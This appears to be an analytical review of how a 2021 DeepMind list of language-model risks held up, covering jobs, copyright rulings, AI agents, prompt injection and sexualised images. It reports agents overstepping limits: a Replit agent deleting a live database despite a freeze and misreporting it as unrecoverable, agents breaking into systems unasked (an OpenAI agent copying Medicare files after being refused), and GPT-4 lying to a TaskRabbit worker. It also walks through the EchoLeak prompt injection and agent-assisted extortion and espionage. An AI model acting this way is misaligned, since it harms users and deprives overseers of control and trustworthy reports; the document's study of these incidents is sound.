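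| Occupation | Jobs in 2019 | Projected change, 2019–29 | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service representatives | 3.0 million | −2% | 2.8 million | −5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 77,000 | +20% | 75,000 | +2% |

Customer-service employment had fallen by more than the projected 2% within five years. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that employment of older workers in the occupation stayed fairly stable or grew, so the fall was concentrated among the young. Some employers attribute their job cuts to AI. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI had allowed the company to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, though Salesforce sells the software he was praising. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 people, but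 a year later it was recruiting humans again because quality had suffered.

The projection for translators was much less accurate. Steady growth of 20% over the decade would have produced about 85,000 jobs by 2024, roughly 10,000 more than there were. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The union surveyed its own members, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

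Ordinary translation software was already reducing demand for translators before ChatGPT, so large language models were not the only cause. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American regions between 2010 and 2023 and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Weidinger and colleagues had given translation as their example of an occupation that might resist automation, but it has turned out to be one of the more exposed.

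### Inequality and the quality of work

Some of the badly paid work that the forecasters expected does exist. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI filter. The claim about inequality cannot be graded, because nobody has counted such jobs worldwide or compared their growth with that of well-paid jobs in AI research.

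The best study of working conditions covers customer service, which was also the DeepMind report's example. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examined 5,172 support staff at one company as it introduced a tool that suggested replies. Staff with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. These results are the opposite of what the forecasters feared, but the study did not measure monotony or workers' control over their work.

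Checking a model's output has become a new task for some people. In the Danish study, 8% of workers, including teachers who looked for signs of ChatGPT in homework, said chatbots had created new tasks for them. In experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025), people who had used AI for one task felt more bored when they did the next one without it. These findings don't show whether jobs in general have become worse, so the claim about job quality also cannot be graded. The entry said little about loss of skill, which is a separate question.

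### Substitutes that do not infringe copyright

The entry on creative work describes a possible loophole in copyright law. A model might produce a story or an article that is different enough from an existing work to be legal, but similar enough for people to read it instead. At scale, this could make creative work less profitable. Weidinger and colleagues treated the reproduction of text from training data as a separate problem.

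American courts have considered a very similar argument. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case depended on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, found that Llama could not reproduce any meaningful part of the books. Neither side's expert had gotten it to produce more than 50 words from any of them.

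Chhabria then considered "market dilution", in which models produce so many competing works that human authors lose sales, even if no single work infringes. He expected little effect on readers of Agatha Christie, but thought that large numbers of machine-written books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. News articles and gardening guides seemed to him more vulnerable than novels, because their readers care less about who wrote them. He thought this argument would often defeat a fair-use defence.

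The judge still ruled for Meta in June 2025, because the authors who sued had offered no real evidence of market dilution. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. The authors had not shown that Llama could write competing books, that such books would reduce their own sales, or that training on copyrighted books made the dilution worse.

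Chhabria's reasoning would partly close the loophole. A machine-written romance may be legal in itself, but the sales it takes from human writers would count against a developer that had copied their novels for training. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected this view. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing works. Chhabria replied that the comparison fails because one person can use a model to generate countless books.

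### The Anthropic settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* led to a $1.5 billion payment over pirated copies of books, not over Claude replacing those books. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), Judge Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He also found that the piracy had displaced demand, since Anthropic could have bought the books. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in a copyright journal, notes that Alsup and the judge in the case against Meta also disagreed about piracy, which did not decide the Meta case.

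Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025. After the cut-off, in July 2026, the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, before costs and fees. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed. The payment per work is four times the usual legal minimum of $750, so it reflects the law's scale of penalties and the risk of a trial rather than any measured loss of sales. The authors also kept the right to sue over what Claude writes. The settlement is therefore very weak evidence for the DeepMind forecast.

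A federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time in September 2026. It held that ROSS Intelligence's use of summaries written by its competitor Westlaw to train a legal search tool was not fair use. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court noted that the tool only returned passages from existing judgments and did not decide how the law applies to models that write new text. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) adds that the court counted harm to a market for licensing training data, which both California judges had refused to do. In early November 2026, The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) described the general question as unsettled.

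### Evidence of lost work and readers

Freelance writers were among the first to lose work. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on the website Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Those who offered writing and similar services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected fields. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that demand fell much more, with about 30% fewer advertisements for writing jobs on a freelancing platform, relative to work that is hard to automate. Much of this writing was probably routine commercial text rather than the art that the DeepMind report discussed.

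News publishers have lost readers in a way that closely matches the forecast. Copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot or search engine can summarise an article in new words and remove the reader's reason to open it. In the Pew Research Center's browsing study, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it did not. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google may show them for questions that need no further reading.

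Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published in January 2026. The US presidential election in November 2024 probably made the fall look larger. Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sent to websites was roughly stable, but it did not publish the figures.

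There is less evidence about books. In September 2023 Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three new titles a day, after concern about machine-written books. Nobody had measured how many sales human authors had lost to them by the end of 2025. One experiment addresses a question the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had left open, whether copying books makes a model a better substitute. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of 50 well-known authors by trained writers and by language models. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the models' versions after further training on an author's complete works. The passages were no longer than 450 words, so the result does not show that a model could write a novel people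 would buy.

The forecast about creative work was partly correct. Models have replaced some freelance writing and probably some visits to news sites, mostly with text that does not infringe copyright. But the evidence is strongest for practical writing, and no study has shown that novelists or poets have lost a substantial part of their market.

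## Agents that carry out attacks or cause damage

By 2025 developers were selling agents, language models that could themselves take actions such as running programs, changing files or sending messages. That year criminals and spies used agents against victims, and agents made destructive mistakes during ordinary work. Security researchers also showed that outsiders could take control of an agent with hidden instructions.

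### How a text model becomes an agent

The model inside an agent still only predicts text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program that works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a task and a description of the tools it can use, such as a web browser or a command line.
2. The model writes text. If part of the text is a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request.
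3. The program adds the result, such as a web page or an error message, to the model's input.
4. The model predicts again from this longer input, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

If someone asks an agent to free up space on a computer, the model might start by writing a command to list the files. The program runs the command and adds the list to the model's input. The model's next command might delete a folder, and it can take effect before anyone has read it. If a chatbot had suggested the same command, the user would have had to copy and run it, with a chance to notice the mistake first.

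Many products therefore ask the user to approve some or all commands. Approval becomes tedious when a task takes hundreds of steps, and users can often switch it off. A small error rate then matters more. If each step has an independent probability $p$ of a destructive mistake, the probability of at least one such mistake in $n$ steps is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an agent had a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand per step, and its mistakes were independent, it would have about a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in a 500-step task. Real mistakes are not independent, and people can undo many of them, but the calculation shows why an agent needs to be more reliable than a chatbot whose user checks each suggestion.

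### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month. According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen material included patient information, bank details, social security numbers and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents.

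The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware does. Claude searched the stolen financial records, suggested how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say whether anyone had paid.

According to Anthropic, the agent made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. But the criminal had given it a file of preferred methods and priorities, and Anthropic later wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this operation. The case is good evidence that one person with an agent could attack many organisations quickly, though weaker evidence of what an agent would do with little direction.

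### The espionage campaign

Anthropic said it found a more autonomous operation in mid-September 2025 and made it public that November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot assess how much the thefts harmed them.

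Human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The last column below is calculated from the typical times the report gives for two stages.

| Stage | Model's time | Human's time | Human share of the total |
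|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | about 1–14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | about 1–14% |

These times exclude the work of building the system that ran Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had done this work and that it was the hardest part. He also said a person reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next stage, and that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic's report had called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

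Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported obtaining login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic first announced that the agent had sent thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second".

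Outside experts mostly objected that they could not check Anthropic's account. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same intruder. Toby Murray, a computer scientist, made the same criticism in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such evidence privately with technology firms and research laboratories.

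Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had actually accelerated. The 80–90% figure doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model improved on the tools the group already had. Anthropic based the figure on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, and ordinary hacking software can perform many operations a second without a language model. Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have needed about ten people is more useful, but it too comes from Anthropic.

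Others questioned the motives of the attackers or of Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's closely monitored model when they could have run their own, and suggested they wanted to be noticed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. LeCun was accusing Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it. Neither suspicion bears directly on whether the intrusions happened.

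Press coverage also made the operation seem larger than it was. CyberScoop's otherwise careful article opens by saying the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that is how many the group targeted.

### Deleted databases and drives

The best-known accident of 2025 happened to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing an agent from Replit, whose service builds software from ordinary-language instructions. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the freeze was only an instruction in the agent's input, and the agent still had permission to alter the database.

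The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. When he asked what had gone wrong, the agent wrote that it had panicked, which many news reports repeated. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they are poor evidence of why the deletion happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which prevents this kind of accident regardless of what the model writes.

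In November an agent in Antigravity, Google's coding product, deleted everything on a drive belonging to a photographer in Greece who was not a software developer. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an automatically written entry in its incident monitor, describes the loss as irreversible. But Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that he had copies of most of the files on another drive, and that several other users said Antigravity had deleted parts of their projects without permission.

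The incident record can overstate such losses. The title of the AI Incident Database's entry on the Replit case refers to "loss of production data", although Lemkin got his data back. The record probably also misses many cases, because companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Standard, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder identifies the affected system as a set of features for managing costs, so customers' own websites and programs may have kept running. The accident became public only because employees talked to the *Financial Times*. They also described a second incident, involving another Amazon agent.

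Amazon blamed the December outage on user error, specifically access settings that gave the engineers' tool too much freedom, and said AI was not the cause. Its explanation is compatible with the employees' account, because either tighter settings or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outage. After the cut-off, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

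None of these accidents is known to have caused physical injury or a very large financial loss. In each case, the damage depended on what the agent had permission to change and whether a backup existed as much as on the model's mistake.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers have written. This material enters the model's input alongside the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the two. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent acts on them as if they came from its user. The programmer Simon Willison gave the attack this name in September 2022, nine months after the DeepMind report.

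In June 2025, Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and send confidential information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published its findings, and said it had not affected any customers.

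Researchers discovered EchoLeak, but a real attacker tried something similar the following month. The attacker added instructions to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. The instructions were in the product itself rather than in a document it read, but they relied on the same weakness. Amazon withdrew the release and said no customer had lost anything.

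By the end of 2025 there were many demonstrations of prompt injection but few publicly confirmed victims. Victims may not know what happened, since an agent that leaks a file can appear to be working normally. Developers have reduced the danger by limiting what agents can access and by asking users to confirm sensitive actions. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

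### How far "increasingly autonomously" reaches

The closest forecast in the DeepMind report is in its entry on malicious code, where Weidinger and colleagues wrote that coding tools might come to generate simple working code "increasingly autonomously". This was correct. An agent can run its own code, read the error message and try again, which is much of the work people still had to do in 2021.

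The forecast covers only the writing of code. In the extortion and espionage cases, the model also ran programs on victims' computers and used the results to decide what to do next. Weidinger and colleagues come slightly closer to this in their overview of malicious uses, where they note that a language model alone may not be enough to cause such harms and that somebody may have to build a more specialised system around it. Klein's account of the espionage campaign fits this remark well. The forecast for deliberate attacks was partly correct. People did less of the work, as forecast, but the model did much more than write code, and almost all the evidence comes from one company.

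The report did not anticipate accidental damage by agents, so this harm counts as missed, even though the known losses were modest. The report's entry on code assumes a malicious user, but neither Lemkin nor Amazon's engineers intended any damage. One sentence in the entry on human-like chatbots warns of harm when people "give authority" to a model's predictions without effective control, but the harm it describes comes from incorrect statements and from people trusting a model because it seems human. The warning would not have taught a reader to keep a model away from a live database.

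Prompt injection also counts as missed. The DeepMind entries cover what a model's developers and users might do wrong, but not what a third party could do to the user through text the model reads.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, after the cut-off, agents broke into computer systems that no one had told them to attack. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

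The intrusion into an Australian government website happened in mid-June 2026, while an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines rather than being tested on hacking. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that when a website refused it some of the data, the agent entered an old portal holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and copied unpublished figures and internal files. The figures were totals for groups of people, and the government believes the agent did not reach anyone's personal data. By September officials knew of at least four intrusions into Australian government sites.

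OpenAI discovered the June intrusion on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. The government called the intrusion unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he explained that staff had treated the matter as a technical problem. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to report a later intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found nothing similar on Australian government sites.

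In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review. Companies will have to report intrusions by their AI agents immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* describes plans for a regulator that can test models independently and impose penalties. The legislation is due in 2027, and until then companies decide for themselves whether to disclose these intrusions. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

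These incidents strengthen the case that the DeepMind report missed a category of harm, since they involved no malicious user and no hijacker. In a DeepMind paper from March 2021, Kenton and colleagues had come closer to the mechanism, warning that a capable system might exploit loopholes in the objective its designers gave it, or tamper with the feedback it received. The Medicare intrusion somewhat resembles exploiting a loophole, since the agent pursued its research task in a way OpenAI had not intended. But the paper was about systems that communicate with people in text, and it mentioned only in passing that someone could connect such a system to machinery.

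## Why the 2021 lists described text generators rather than agents

The DeepMind report has no entry for models that act on their own, although by 2025 such models were breaking into companies' systems and deleting databases. Some of the report's other gaps follow from limits its authors stated, but the absence of agents is harder to explain.

### The limits of the DeepMind report

Weidinger and colleagues named several matters that they had left out. The table sets these beside harms that came to light later.

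| Left out | What this meant | Harm outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data labellers' working conditions, energy used in training | Rising energy use of training runs, copying of pirated books |
| Specific applications | No examples in 2021; psychotherapy chatbots in 2022 | Harm to users of companion apps |
| Capabilities several years away | Abilities several "step changes" beyond the best models | Possibly attacks by agents |
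| Language combined with other domains | Vision, robotics | Fraud with cloned voices, sexualised images |

The 2022 version had a narrower scope. In it, Weidinger and colleagues considered only risks in the best language models of the time. They considered these models "raw", meaning apart from any particular product except general chatbots.

None of these exclusions clearly covers an agent that works by typing commands. It uses only text, and its harm comes from use rather than training. The report discusses coding assistants, so the agent isn't clearly excluded as a specific application either. Readers of the limitations section would not have learned that the list omitted actions.

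The report's examples show that its authors pictured a language model as a system that writes text for a person. They illustrated almost every risk with an invented exchange in which a person types a request and the model writes a reply. For cyber attacks, the person asks for a virus to modify the Panama Canal Authority's IT systems, and the model supplies working or nearly working code, which somebody would still have to run. They note in a footnote that the dialogue format is only for illustration and that language models have many other uses. But the uses named in the appendix, such as translation and summarising, also produce text for a person to read. Even the "advanced care robots" mentioned in the report appear as machines that people might talk to.

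### Language agents and delegate agents

The DeepMind report often uses the word "agent", but with a meaning almost opposite to the current one. Its appendix defines language agents as systems that can output only text in natural language. Weidinger and colleagues took this definition from a March 2021 DeepMind paper by Kenton and colleagues, which contrasted language agents with "delegate agents". A delegate agent acts on a person's behalf, like the cleaning robots in earlier alignment research.

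Kenton and colleagues concentrated on language agents because language models were improving quickly and companies can release software faster than physical products. They also considered language agents "arguably safer", and so a sensible place to start, because a system that can only write has less power over its surroundings. They limited the paper to natural rather than synthetic language, which seems to exclude computer code.

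They conceded that connecting a language agent to machinery would blur the distinction. They also described a second route to action, in which a system manipulates its human gatekeeper into giving it unrestricted internet access. Manipulation proved unnecessary because developers deliberately gave models internet access and other tools to make their products more useful. The actions that caused trouble by 2025 were mostly digital, such as changing files, which falls between producing text and controlling a robot.

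### WebGPT

In December 2021, the month the DeepMind report appeared, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described an early agent of this intermediate kind in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple web browser.

At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question and the text of the current page. It must reply with one of a few commands, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Browsing stops when the model writes a command to end it or reaches a limit, which was 100 actions in the main tests. The model then writes an answer based on the passages it has quoted. The agents of 2025 run on the same loop but have many more permitted actions.

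In 56% of comparisons, people preferred the best model's answers to those of the humans who had demonstrated how to use the browser. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

The DeepMind report was largely finished before WebGPT appeared, but the 2022 version cites it. Weidinger and colleagues mention WebGPT under misinformation, as a model that performed better because it searched for sources and cited them. They describe the results accurately, but they treat web access only as a remedy for false answers and add no risk for a model that chooses its own actions on the internet.

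Nakano and colleagues did consider that risk. They wrote that if the model could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer, and training could reinforce this behavior if the model came across it. They judged the danger "very low" because the model could only run searches and follow existing links. They added that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher burden of proof on safety.

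Their judgement about WebGPT itself was probably right, but they had described only what the model might do to the web. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, examines how web content might affect the model. It finds that WebGPT was more exposed to most harmful inputs than a language model without a browser, because it read outside pages without cleaning them first. WebGPT also had no defence against text that replaced its goal with another. An attacker who exploited this could have achieved little beyond a bad answer or a pointless search, but the same weakness matters much more in an assistant that can read a company's emails.

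By 2024, language models could fill out forms on websites. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) tested a model on live websites and listed financial transactions and application forms among the sensitive operations. The researchers saw that their agent could generate harmful actions, so they checked every action by hand before allowing it.

### Four possible explanations

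Neither version of the DeepMind list gives a reason for leaving out actions, so any explanation has to be an inference from the texts.

In 2021 nearly every language-model product returned text to a person, which helps explain why the lists used text generators as examples. It is a weaker explanation for why they left out agents, because Weidinger and colleagues discussed other products that hardly existed, including companions and educational assistants built on language models.

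Weidinger and colleagues' standard of evidence may also have contributed to the focus on text. The 2022 version bases its anticipated risks on what other language technologies had already done, which favoured harms with a precedent in chatbots, voice assistants or automated propaganda. The precedents for harmful actions came from robotics and games, such as a simulated racing boat that went round in circles because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. But Weidinger and colleagues did not apply the standard strictly. The table of evidence in the 2021 appendix has no reference for the risk to jobs. The 2022 version draws on industrial robots when it discusses employment, so it could have drawn on robotics for harmful actions too.

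The explanation that best fits the texts is a division of labour between research fields. For some of the longer-term risks, the DeepMind report refers readers to Kenton and colleagues and to a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and others on "Oracle AI", a powerful system that acts only by answering questions. Both references concern systems that communicate. Kenton and colleagues left action to earlier alignment research, which was mostly about hypothetical robots. Someone who followed these references would have read about chatbots that mislead people and robots that break things, but very little about chatbots that run commands. Four people worked on both the DeepMind report and the Kenton paper, so a lack of contact between the two teams can't explain the gap.

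The formal definition of a language model, a probability distribution over text, does not rule out agents, because commands are also text. According to the 2021 appendix, developers can train language models on programming languages. In May 2022, a month before the shorter version appeared, DeepMind itself announced Gato, a single model that could chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato handled actions as items in a sequence, much as a language model handles words.

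What the definition omits is everything around the model. An agent's behaviour at step $t$ has two parts:

$$a_t \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text the model receives, $P$ is the model's probability distribution, $a_t$ is the command drawn from it, and $f$ is what the surrounding program and the outside world do with that command. In WebGPT, $f$ could only search, open and quote pages. In the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database, $f$ included permission to change live data. The same model can be harmless with one $f$ and destructive with another, so researchers who study "raw" models, and therefore examine only $P$, will miss the difference. The decision to study raw models therefore explains the lists' focus on text generators better than the definition does, and it reinforced the division of labour.

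### Was the omission reasonable?

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford survey from August 2021, warned in its abstract that people lacked a clear understanding of what large models were "even capable of", and listed robotic manipulation among the capabilities it covered. Its safety section suggests that existing models might be far from posing large-scale dangers, but calls the breadth of their abilities a clear change from earlier systems. Weidinger and colleagues recommended the survey to readers interested in models that combine language with vision or robotics.

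In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave the warning a firmer basis in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that a model's general performance improves predictably with size, while particular skills can appear suddenly. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with 13 billion parameters and 80% for GPT-3, with 175 billion.

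Ganguli and colleagues also argued that a developer may not discover a model's skill until somebody asks for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could steer it to any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything the model could do. In an experiment, the researchers asked language models to predict which defendants would reoffend, though they thought nobody should use the models for this. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% that COMPAS, a commercial tool, achieved. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

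These warnings were correct but very general. Someone who accepted all of them would have expected surprises without knowing that one would be an agent deleting files. Even Ganguli and colleagues, writing about unforeseen abilities, chose examples in which a model produces text. That suggests much of the field, not just DeepMind, overlooked agents.

The forecasters were also partly right about timing. OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins in March 2023, less than two years after the forecasters had finished most of their work. But the serious incidents date from 2025, so harmful agents were "several years" away if that phrase means about four.

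The omission was therefore reasonable in 2021, when the authors had seen no prominent language model that used tools. It was less reasonable in June 2022, because by then they had read the WebGPT paper, which briefly discussed the risk they left out. Their list gave one sentence to exam cheating. Without predicting any incident, they could have warned developers in another sentence that a model's danger depends on what its output can control.

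### Sexualised images made by chatbots

The lists left out images for different reasons, and with more visible consequences. Sexual deepfakes were already common in 2021. The security firm Deeptrace had reported in 2019 that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornography made without the subject's consent. In January 2021, OpenAI showed DALL-E, a model that drew pictures from written descriptions. Making sexual deepfakes still took some skill or a specialised app until chatbots removed that obstacle.

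In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same conversation. The language model interpreted the request, and an image model generated the picture. A similar problem had appeared in August, when xAI gave its image and video generator a "spicy" setting and The Verge reported that it had produced topless footage of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity.

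The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The second estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The group did not analyse users' requests, so it could not say how many images were made by altering a real person's photograph without consent. The *New York Times* gave a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

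Most of these images date from after the cut-off. In January 2026 xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X.

Sexualised images count as a missed harm, but the miss is weak evidence about the forecasters' foresight, since they openly excluded images and named a document that discussed image models. Leaving out images made more sense for a research paper than for anyone using the list to check a product. By 2025 the major chatbots handled text, pictures and sound together, and a sexualised image harms its victim whichever part of the system produced it.

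### When later lists added agents

Agents entered the risk literature in early 2023. That February, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, argued that researchers should anticipate harms from systems that pursue goals and affect the world with little human involvement. In March, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 included risks from its interactions with other systems. It described a test in which the model, with researchers' help, messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. Technical research was changing too. *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, a survey from the same month, has a section on language models as interactive agents that use tools, though it is not a list of risks.

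In August 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security, produced a more practical list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. It put prompt injection first and included "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. The Replit accident, almost two years later, fits this description well. OWASP published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025.

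DeepMind's researchers also widened their scope. In October 2023, Weidinger and others published a framework for evaluating safety that covered images, audio and video as well as text. In April 2024, a large group that included Gabriel, Kenton and Weidinger published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. It defines an assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, which combines the two categories that Kenton and colleagues had separated in 2021.

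Safety methods have changed more slowly than the lists. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes research in which a model given chat-based safety training behaved well on prompts like those in its training but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. The survey attributes this to gaps in the training, not to deception by the model.

Li and Zhao go further in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), published after the cut-off. They argue that teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests suits chatbots, because the harm is in the text itself. But whether an agent's action is harmful depends on who authorised it and where it takes effect, which the model may be unable to know. They report that refusal training made agents worse at multi-step tasks even when there was no threat, and still left them open to attack. They conclude that developers must enforce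 "least privilege" outside the model, giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

Replit's separation of test databases from live ones is one way to restrict permissions. But tight permissions can't prevent every harmful action, because some tasks require dangerous permissions. An assistant that answers email must be able to read private messages and send replies, and an attacker needs little more than that to steal information.
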